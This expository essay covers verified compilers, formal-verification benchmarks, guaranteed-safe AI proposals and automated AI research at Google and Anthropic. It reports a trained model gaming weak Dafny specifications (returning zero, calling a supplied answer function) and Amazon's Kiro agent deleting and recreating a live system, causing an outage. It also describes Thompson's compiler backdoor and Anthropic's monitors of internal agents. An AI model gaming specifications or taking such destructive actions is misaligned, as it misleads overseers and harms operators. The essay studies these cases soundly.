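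In tests of multiplication and squaring for nine primes on ten processors, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code from the C compiler GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang, another C compiler. It was also 4% faster on average than assembly code that Bitcoin's developers had tuned by hand. For that comparison, CryptOpt started from Bitcoin's own C code, which has no matching program in Fiat Cryptography, so the checker couldn't verify the code it produced.

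These routines are unusually easy to check because they have no loops or branches. The requirement of "same answers, less time" also doesn't guarantee security. Code that skipped a multiplication whenever a bit of the secret key was zero would give the right answers and run faster, but an attacker could learn the key by timing it. CryptOpt avoids this because its changes never add a choice that depends on secret data.

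Faster encryption doesn't help CryptOpt find the next improvement, so the process isn't recursive. A compiler has a better chance of improving itself recursively because it can compile itself.

### What happens when a compiler compiles itself

Let $C$ be a compiler. It is correct if, for every program $p$,

$$\mathrm{behaviour}(C(p)) = \mathrm{behaviour}(p).$$

The compiler's own source code is one such program. If we substitute it for $p$, the theorem implies that the compiled compiler behaves as its source code specifies, so it also computes the function $C$. The theorem therefore applies to the compiled compiler, to the compiler it produces, and so on.

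CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML, has a verified compiler. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and others wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved it correct. A tool translated the function into CakeML source code, with a proof that the two agree. They then ran the function on this source code inside HOL4, which produced a compiler in machine code and a theorem that the machine code implements the original function. A compiled program may stop early if it runs out of memory, but the correctness proof rules out wrong answers caused by the compiler.

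CakeML's theorem also addresses an attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. An attacker changes a compiler's source code so that the compiler secretly adds a back door to a certain program and adds the same change to any new version of itself. The attacker compiles the compiler once, then deletes the change from the source. Every later version still contains the attack, but nobody can find it by reading the source. The theorem is about the machine code itself, so it would expose such a change. However, HOL4 runs on an ordinary compiler, so an attacker could still try to corrupt the proof assistant.

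A verified compiler stays correct however many times it recompiles itself, but it doesn't keep getting faster. Suppose developers add an optimisation that makes programs run in 20% less time. The old compiler compiles the new compiler's source code into version 1, which can apply the optimisation to other programs but was itself compiled without it. Version 1 takes 100 seconds to compile the same source code into version 2, which does the same job in 80 seconds. Version 2 then produces version 3, which is identical to version 2 because versions 1 and 2 compute the same function and received the same input. Every later round gives the same result. GCC's developers test for this by comparing versions 2 and 3, and treat any difference as a sign of a bug.

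A compiler that searches for fast code could gain a little more, since a faster compiler can try more candidates in the same time. Suppose that doubling the number of candidates makes the resulting code 2% faster. A compiler that has become 20% faster could try 1.2 times as many, which is about a quarter of a doubling and would bring another 0.5%. The next round would add about 0.015%. The gains would keep their size only if a compiler that was 1% faster found code that was another 1% faster. Even then the gains would have to end, because any program needs some time to run. Lasting progress would require new optimisations, as with Yampolskiy's compiler.

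### Chlipala's proposal

Chlipala, who worked on both Fiat Cryptography and CryptOpt, thinks compilers would still be a good way to study self-improvement. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, he challenges researchers to build a compiler that can compile itself, uses large amounts of parallel computing to search for better code, and comes with a proof that it is safe.

Chlipala argues, in part, that the problem is real. Compilers such as XLA and Triton produce the code that runs AI models, so a better one reduces the number of chips and data centres that companies need. Researchers can also work on the problem now, with little risk of a disaster outside the laboratory. They have decades of experience with self-compiling compilers and a clear definition of correctness. He uses security flaws as a substitute for the behaviour of a hostile superintelligence. Such flaws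 also make a system act against its owners' wishes, and clever people already try to exploit them.

He warns that the obvious definition of correctness isn't enough. Suppose a company runs a compiler as an online service, and its customers want to keep their code secret. CryptOpt can implement the same addition with any of several instructions. A compiler could choose between two of them based on one bit of another customer's code. Every compiled program would be correct, but one with 1,000 such choices could reveal 1,000 bits of the other customer's code.

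One solution is to require that other customers' secrets make no difference to the output:

```lean
def NoLeak (compile : Program → Secret → Code) : Prop :=
  ∀ p s₁ s₂, compile p s₁ = compile p s₂
```

For any program `p`, the compiler produces the same code whichever secret is present. Developers can still choose among many compilers, as long as each one's output depends only on information it is allowed to use. Chlipala suggests a similar approach for AI in general, in which people define a set of acceptable behaviours and the system makes a single choice from it, which may surprise them.

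The requirement would be hard to meet for the searching compiler he proposes. If the compiler times candidate code on a shared computer, other customers' activity can slightly change the timings and so affect which code it chooses. The time the compiler takes to answer can also leak information, and `NoLeak` doesn't cover time. The developers could run the search on a separate machine and make the response time constant, but only if they thought of these risks in advance.

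A compiler's job stays the same however much it improves, so success would show how a system can change itself and still meet a known requirement, with the rules of proof fixed at the start, as Chlipala proposes. It would tell us less about AI systems whose requirements nobody has managed to write down.

It's unclear how much of this work AI could do today. The research organisation Basis has set a smaller challenge, to have a model write a verified compiler. A reader commenting on Chlipala's essay says the task seems beyond current models, but this is weak evidence and may already be out of date. Claude has since written con-leche and its proof of correctness, though under heavy supervision.

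### Writing a program and its proof

Several benchmarks from 2025 test whether a model can write a new program and prove that it meets a specification. When VERINA came out, the best general-purpose model found a valid proof for fewer than 5% of its tasks with a single attempt at each. CLEVER, which has 161 problems, also tests whether the model can write the specification. The model reads an English description, writes a specification, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people. It must then write a program and prove that the program is correct. The methods first tested on CLEVER completed at most one problem.

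The largest of these benchmarks, vericoding, has more than 12,000 specifications in three languages. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that the success rate in Lean was only 27% at the benchmark's release. In Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, the models together solved 82%.

Yao's paper is one of two MIT theses from May 2026 on this subject. He chose 423 of the Lean specifications, including all of VERINA, and left out groups from less reliable sources, such as automatic translation of informal Python code. In the original test, a model gets five attempts. On each retry it receives only the specification, its last program and Lean's errors. Yao's agent keeps the whole conversation, can search Mathlib, and can reason before it answers. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A "call" is one request to the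 model, which the model can use to search or to submit code.

| Method | Large-number arithmetic (62) | VerifiedCogen (172) | VERINA (189) | All (423) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.7% | 33.1% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Agent, 10 calls | 19.4% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Agent, 20 calls | 32.3% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 79.7% |
| Agent, 50 calls | 87.1% | 96.5% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| Tree search, 50 calls | 72.6% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 88.2% |

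The workflow clearly matters a great deal, but Yao changed three things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The model matters too, since the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached only 57.0% with 50 calls and the same tools.

Tree search solved fewer tasks than a single agent, although Yao had expected it to do better because an agent can get stuck on its first idea. In tree search, a parent agent suggested different strategies and sent subagents to try them. Yao's first version gave new subagents the unfinished proofs but not the earlier subagents' conversations, and it solved 67.8% of tasks. The new subagents spent most of their time looking up lemmas, making about 11 searches for each submission, compared with 5 for the single agent. When Yao let them build on earlier conversations, the result rose to 88.2%. On the hardest tasks, tree search was ahead for much of the run and then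 fell behind, perhaps because changing strategy interrupts slow progress on a good one.

Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, had more success with breaking problems up. His system divides a proof into smaller goals, solves each one, and uses another model to decide when to revise the plan. It solved 18 of 26 Lean tasks that an earlier attempt had failed to solve, while simply repairing failed answers solved 12. But it used about 20 times as many calls and cost $133 instead of $19, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing problems solves more tasks for the same money.

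EasyProver has solved all of VERINA, so the benchmark is now close to useless as a measure of progress. Tan also introduced a harder test, Dalek-Bench, which comes from a Rust library for the same kind of encryption as Fiat Cryptography. Each task requires proving several intermediate facts and then a main theorem about real code. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 3 without tools and 5 with them, while Tan's more elaborate system solved 2. These results are for an older model and a limited budget, but they suggest that high scores on short exercises are weak evidence that a system can verify existing software.

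### When the specification is wrong

Tan also trained a small language model to write verified programs in Dafny. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and training reinforced the better ones. An attempt got full credit if Dafny verified it and a little credit if it only compiled. The average score on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

This looked like rapid learning until Tan read some of the programs. One problem, from a programming contest, is to find the smallest size of box that will hold a collection of cowbells. Here is a simplified version of the specification, with the model's answer between the last two brackets:

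```dafny
method BoxSize(bells: seq<int>, boxes: int) returns (answer: int)
  requires ValidInput(bells, boxes)
  ensures answer >= 0
{
  answer := 0;
}
```

The only requirement on the answer is that it isn't negative, so Dafny correctly accepts zero. A better specification would define what it means for the bells to fit, then require that they fit in boxes of size `answer` and in no smaller ones:

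```dafny
  ensures Fits(bells, boxes, answer)
  ensures forall s :: 0 <= s < answer ==> !Fits(bells, boxes, s)
```

In another problem, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model just called it. A user who wanted the answer would be happy with that program, but the model learned nothing about solving problems. Tan examined only five problems closely, so we don't know how much of the rise came from tricks like these.

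He then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade every specification in the larger vericoding collection for accuracy, difficulty and whether it gave away the answer. About half the tasks passed. Training on them was much less successful, with the held-out score peaking at 24.7% and falling to 9.7% by the end. These problems were harder as well as better specified, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the tricks alone.

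Removing easy problems also leaves the model with less to learn from, because this type of training needs some attempts at a problem to succeed and others to fail. If each of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K.$$

With eight attempts, this is 99% when $p$ is a half but only 8% when $p$ is 1%.

In a third experiment, a larger model received Dafny's error messages and could try again up to three times. Its success rate rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis compares the 31.1% with the earlier 9.7%, but that came from a smaller model with one attempt. The larger model improved mostly at first attempts rather than repairs. In a sample of 320 held-out runs, 87 succeeded at the first attempt and only 3 after a failure.

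People can catch many weak specifications by testing them on wrong answers. With two cowbells of sizes 2 and 5 and one box, the right answer is 7, but the original specification also accepts 0, 6 and 8. The better one should accept only 7. This test takes seconds and needs no proof, but someone has to know the right answer, and a specification can pass a few tests and still be wrong on other inputs. CLEVER's method of proving two specifications equivalent is stronger, though it requires people to write one of them.

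This matters more in a self-improvement loop than in a single program, because each round of training makes the model better at finding whatever the specification permits. Letting the same model write the specifications wouldn't solve the problem, because it could score higher by writing easier ones. Even a model that doesn't game the score can get the programmer's intent wrong, as Leanstral apparently did with most of the violations it flagged.

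### What could a specification say about a learned model?

A neural network that recognises road signs might be required never to change its label because of small changes to a photograph. Researchers can sometimes prove this by tracking the range of every number in the network, much as Fiat Cryptography does to choose the size of its variables. Suppose a tiny network calculates $3a - 2b + 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the brightness of two pixels, and outputs "stop" rather than another label if the result is positive. For $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, the result is 1.8. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 1.3, so the label can't change.

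In larger networks the ranges quickly become too wide, because errors build up over many layers. For example, if $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, then $a - a$ is always zero, but a method that treats the two terms separately gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. More exact methods take much longer. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one to prove properties of an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions, whose networks had only 300 hidden units each.

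The requirement is also weak, because a network that labels every photograph "stop" meets it. To prove that the labels are right, someone would need a formal definition of a photograph of a stop sign, and people train neural networks partly because they can't write such definitions.

It is even harder to specify that a language model should never help anyone build a weapon, because no formula identifies the texts that would help. A second neural network could classify the outputs, but a proof would then show only that the second network labels them acceptable.

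The software around a model is much easier to specify. An agent might propose commands to an ordinary program, called a gate, which carries out only those on a list of permitted actions. Developers can verify the gate without knowing the model's weights. Tan's thesis describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro responded to a routine problem in 2025 by deleting and recreating a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A gate that prohibited such deletions would have prevented the outage.

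Cedar, an Amazon tool for writing permissions of this kind, has a formal specification in Lean. Its developers test the production code extensively against the Lean version, so the code can still contain errors even if every theorem about the specification is true.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, who supervised both MIT theses, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose extending proof from gates to an AI system's effects on the world. They argue that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI much more intelligent than people, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is mathematically impossible. A powerful AI would find the proofs, and a simple checker would verify them. They also hope that AI can turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Finally, they hope that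 chips could block any program that lacks a suitable proof.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as

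$$P_M(\text{the AI causes an unacceptable outcome}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the world model and $\varepsilon$ is the highest risk that people will accept. For the water tank in an earlier section, $M$ would describe the pumps, valves and sensors, and the unacceptable outcome would be an overflow.

Andrew Dickson criticised these plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Defenders can fairly reply that engineers also design bridges with mathematical models, and that Dalrymple and colleagues make their guarantee explicitly conditional on the world model. But that condition can matter more than the proof. If the proof limits the risk of an overflow to one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong about something important, such as a valve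 that sticks, the real risk could be as high as 2%. And unlike a bridge, an AI that searches for the best plan allowed by a faulty model may well find one that depends on the fault.

Dickson also argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems far too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, researchers would need to predict its effects on the human body, and they can't. One reply is to prove something narrower, such as that a DNA synthesiser's software never makes a sequence on a list of known dangers. That would be useful, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new dangerous sequence. A machine that makes only sequences on an approved list would be safer, but useless for much research.

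Even a good model needs accurate information about the current state of the world, and Dickson doubts that people could collect it and keep it up to date. Someone may have replaced a sensor or tampered with a chip since the last inspection. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simple backup system when the two differ. In the water tank, that could mean closing the valve. This works when there is a safe way to stop and enough time to do it, but it depends on working sensors to detect the mismatch.

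Finally, Dickson doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help. Finding proofs now looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did when he was writing. According to Tan's thesis, in 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved long-standing open problems posed by Paul Erdős. But most of Dickson's objections concern the model of the world and the measurements that go into it, and a better prover can't supply missing facts such as whether a valve is about to stick.

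The case for formal guarantees is strongest for things that people can define exactly, such as a program's output or the commands that a gate lets through. A proof about a gate also remains valid when developers retrain the model behind it, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's weights. An AI could use Milawa's approach to replace the gate with a faster one. But a more capable model might find a harmful plan made entirely of permitted actions, so people would need to review the permissions each time the model improved.

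## Automated AI research in the laboratories

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Some of this work resembles CryptOpt's search for faster encryption code, but the companies mostly rely on timings, tests and researchers' opinions rather than proofs. The best-documented examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's use of Claude.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves a program by asking language models for edits and building on the ones that score well. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. In simplified form:

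```text
collection = [the user's program, with its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose a parent and a few other programs from the collection
    show them, with their scores, to a Gemini model
    new = the parent with the model's edits
    run new and score it
    add new to the collection
```

In AlphaEvolve, a fast Gemini model generates most of the ideas, and a slower, stronger one occasionally adds better ones. The system runs easy tests on new programs first, so it wastes little time on bad ones. It can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, but unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code, it mainly edits other programs.

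Some of its results can be checked exactly. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can confirm the method is correct by expanding the formula for each of the 16 entries in the product.

Google's engineering problems don't have a right answer of this kind. In one, AlphaEvolve looked for a rule to decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. If a job would use a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the rule it found gives the machine this score:

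$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The scheduler favours machines with higher scores, though it also weighs other factors. A machine where the job would use half of each free resource scores −3. One where it would use 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory scores −5.25, because the job would leave a lot of memory with little processor capacity. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that weren't used in the search, then adopted it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad rule could have wasted capacity but couldn't have sent a job to a machine without room for it.

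### How a 23% speed-up becomes a 1% saving

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. (A kernel here is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a chip, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) This one multiplies matrices that are too big for the chip's fast memory, so it splits them into tiles. If a matrix is 4,096 numbers wide and the tiles are 128 wide, the chip has to load each number about 32 times. Tiles 256 wide halve that to 16, but tiles that are too big don't fit in the fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip.

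AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the tile size. It timed each candidate on real chips, using half of a collection of matrix shapes from Google's own work. The developers kept the other half for testing. The search could change only how the kernel divided the calculation. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

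These two figures show roughly how much of the training time the kernel took. Let $f$ be that share. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, so it saves 19%. The saving on the whole run is therefore

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01,$$

which gives $f$ ≈ 5.3%. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, $f$ is about 4.3%. The 1% is also a rounded figure, so this is only an estimate.) Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time, because the other 95% would have stayed the same.

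Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In general, if a task takes a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times as fast. To speed up training a lot, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many different parts of it.

Gemini helped to shorten its own training, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, so there is a feedback loop. But a 1% saving on a 100-day training run is one day, which would hardly make the next Gemini better at finding faster kernels. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days instead of several months, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks.

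Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The company has also used it to improve neural network components and generate synthetic data. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

People still do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and other experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. Google researchers met a related problem when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search removed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). But performance on held-out measures lagged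 behind the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising, and the researchers had to find out why before running a larger search.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

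Opus 4 cut the original code's running time by about 67%, and the newer Mythos Preview cut it by about 98%. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's 23% is a better guide to what is possible with code that experts have already tuned.

The comparison between models is more useful than the number 52. Anthropic gives successive versions of Claude the same problem and compares the improvements they find, which is fairly close to the direct test of recursion in the first section. However, the code they speed up isn't the code that trains Claude. If a similar job took 10% of the time in a real project, making it 3 times as fast would speed up the project by about 7%, and making it 52 times as fast by about 11%.

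Anthropic also gave Claude a more open-ended research problem, to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it recovered of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap. Two people recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

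The agents designed all their own experiments, which is much closer to research than speeding up a program. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell which of two methods was better. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the highest levels:

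- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of a task under a person's close direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI does most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises.
- AL5, fully autonomous: AI finds the problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without anyone's involvement.

Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

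IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, which it took from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it. Both this index and the results of the training-code task are the company's own measurements. Chen and colleagues put a model's unaided judgement of its own work at the bottom of their ranking of evaluators. Claude's judgement was aided by records here, but outside researchers should still rate a random sample of the tasks to see whether they agree.

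The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in Claude's abilities. Suppose researchers used to correct Claude every hour on one category of task and now correct it once a day. The whole category could move from "collaborates" to "leads" at once, even though Claude was already doing most of the work. And the index doesn't measure how much each task improves the model. A person who makes one good decision about what to train may contribute more than an agent that completes a hundred routine jobs.

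As Claude does more, people have less time to check each piece of work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an Anthropic study from October, which found that agents in interactive sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person. If so, making the agent twice as fast would shorten a session by only about 10%. The Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week.

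Other AI systems monitor the agents. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the records afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, and sends about 50 of these to people. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so a harmless but wrong experiment would pass.

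### Research without a score

Much AI research has no numerical score that an agent can use to judge whether it is doing well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

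The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They also finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

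The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, so the agents had a fairly good evaluator. But they couldn't work out what to do with its criticism, and they responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar results. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these failures may already be less common. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of those models.

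Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

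### Has AI sped up the development of AI?

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it. The company accepts that lines of code overstate the gain.

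Model progress sped up by less. In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the research's speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Amdahl's law could explain most of the difference. If AI makes people four times as fast at 60% of the work, and the other 40% is waiting for experiments to run, the whole process is only 1/(0.4 + 0.6/4) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

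The best outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to unreleased results, information about computing, and staff interviews. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing didn't explain it. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with the company's statement in August.

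This estimate has several weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, so it may exaggerate the real gain. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. The published report leaves out most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed to keep it from competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies a more general problem: almost all the evidence on automated AI research comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

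Even if the 1.9 figure is right, progress may not keep accelerating. A company that doubles its speed once and stays there makes faster progress, but continued acceleration requires each better model to increase the speed by enough to produce the next increase. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* consider the most uncertain link in this feedback loop to be how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how well developers use a given amount of computing.

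If each gain leads to a smaller one, as in the halving example in the first section, the acceleration fades. The economists list several possible causes, including shortages of data, computing and time for experiments, and the possibility that models improve at research without improving at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their estimates as a loose first draft. METR's later figure for Anthropic helps with one part of the calculation, but it covers only one company over one year. Nobody yet has a series of such figures that would show whether the feedback is getting stronger.

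### What judges each part of the work

Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Such a list would make companies easier to compare. The table is a rough attempt to sort six kinds of task by how their results can be judged.

| Task | What a proof could establish | What measurement shows | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
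| Kernels | The new code gives the same results as the old | Speed and energy use | How much rounding error to allow |
| Data selection | No exact copy of a test question is in the training data | Whether a model trained on the data scores higher | Which abilities matter |
| Architecture | The parts fit together and need a certain number of operations | Accuracy after training | Which designs deserve an expensive test |
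| Training runs | Software on thousands of chips follows the intended calculation | Cost, crashes and error on held-out text | Whether to continue, change the plan or stop |
| Evaluation | A Lean proof or a verified program is correct | Scores on other tests | Whether the tests represent useful work |
| Choice of goals | Formally stated goals don't contradict each other | Whether users like the result | What the model is for |

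Kernels are the most promising candidates for proof, because the old code can serve as the specification. But computers round numbers, so changing the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer can't store 100,000,001 exactly and rounds it down, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Many fast kernels change the order of additions, so a useful specification would have to limit the error rather than require identical answers.

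When developers choose data or an architecture, they want to know whether the trained model will be better, and a proof covers only a small part of that. They find out by training the model. Since full-sized runs are expensive, they usually compare designs on small models first and hope that the best one is also the best at a larger scale. A proof can't replace that experiment, for the same reason that a Gödel machine can't prove that new weights will be better at labelling future photographs.

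### Proof assistants in this work

The published accounts of AlphaEvolve's engineering work and Anthropic's automation index don't describe any use of a proof assistant. Google's closest equivalent involves its AI chips. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google required the new design to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that it still worked. Novikov and colleagues don't specify the methods, which could include a formal proof that the two circuits are equivalent. (The change itself was modest. Other design software found the same saving independently at a later stage.)

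For the scheduler and the matrix kernel, Google restricted what AlphaEvolve could change. A new tile size may slow the kernel, but it shouldn't change the product of two matrices. This argument is sensible, but it holds only if the surrounding code is correct for every tile size. A single proof covering every tile size, like Fiat Cryptography's proof for different primes, would let an AI try far more ambitious changes.

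In documented cases, AI developers use proof assistants mainly to train and test models on mathematics and verified programming. For example, Lean checked the proofs that AlphaProof and Leanstral found during training, but it did not check whether their new weights were better than the old ones.

AI companies may use proof assistants elsewhere without saying so publicly. They have a good reason to use them. At Anthropic, for example, human code review has become a bottleneck, and Claude now reviews every proposed change as well. When the company tested this automated review on past incidents on its website, claude.ai, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. A proof would let engineers read a short specification instead of thousands of lines of code, and would catch every bug that violated the specification. But someone would have to write the specification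 before the bug appeared. For much of the code in a research project, that would take longer than reading the code, which people may run once and throw away.
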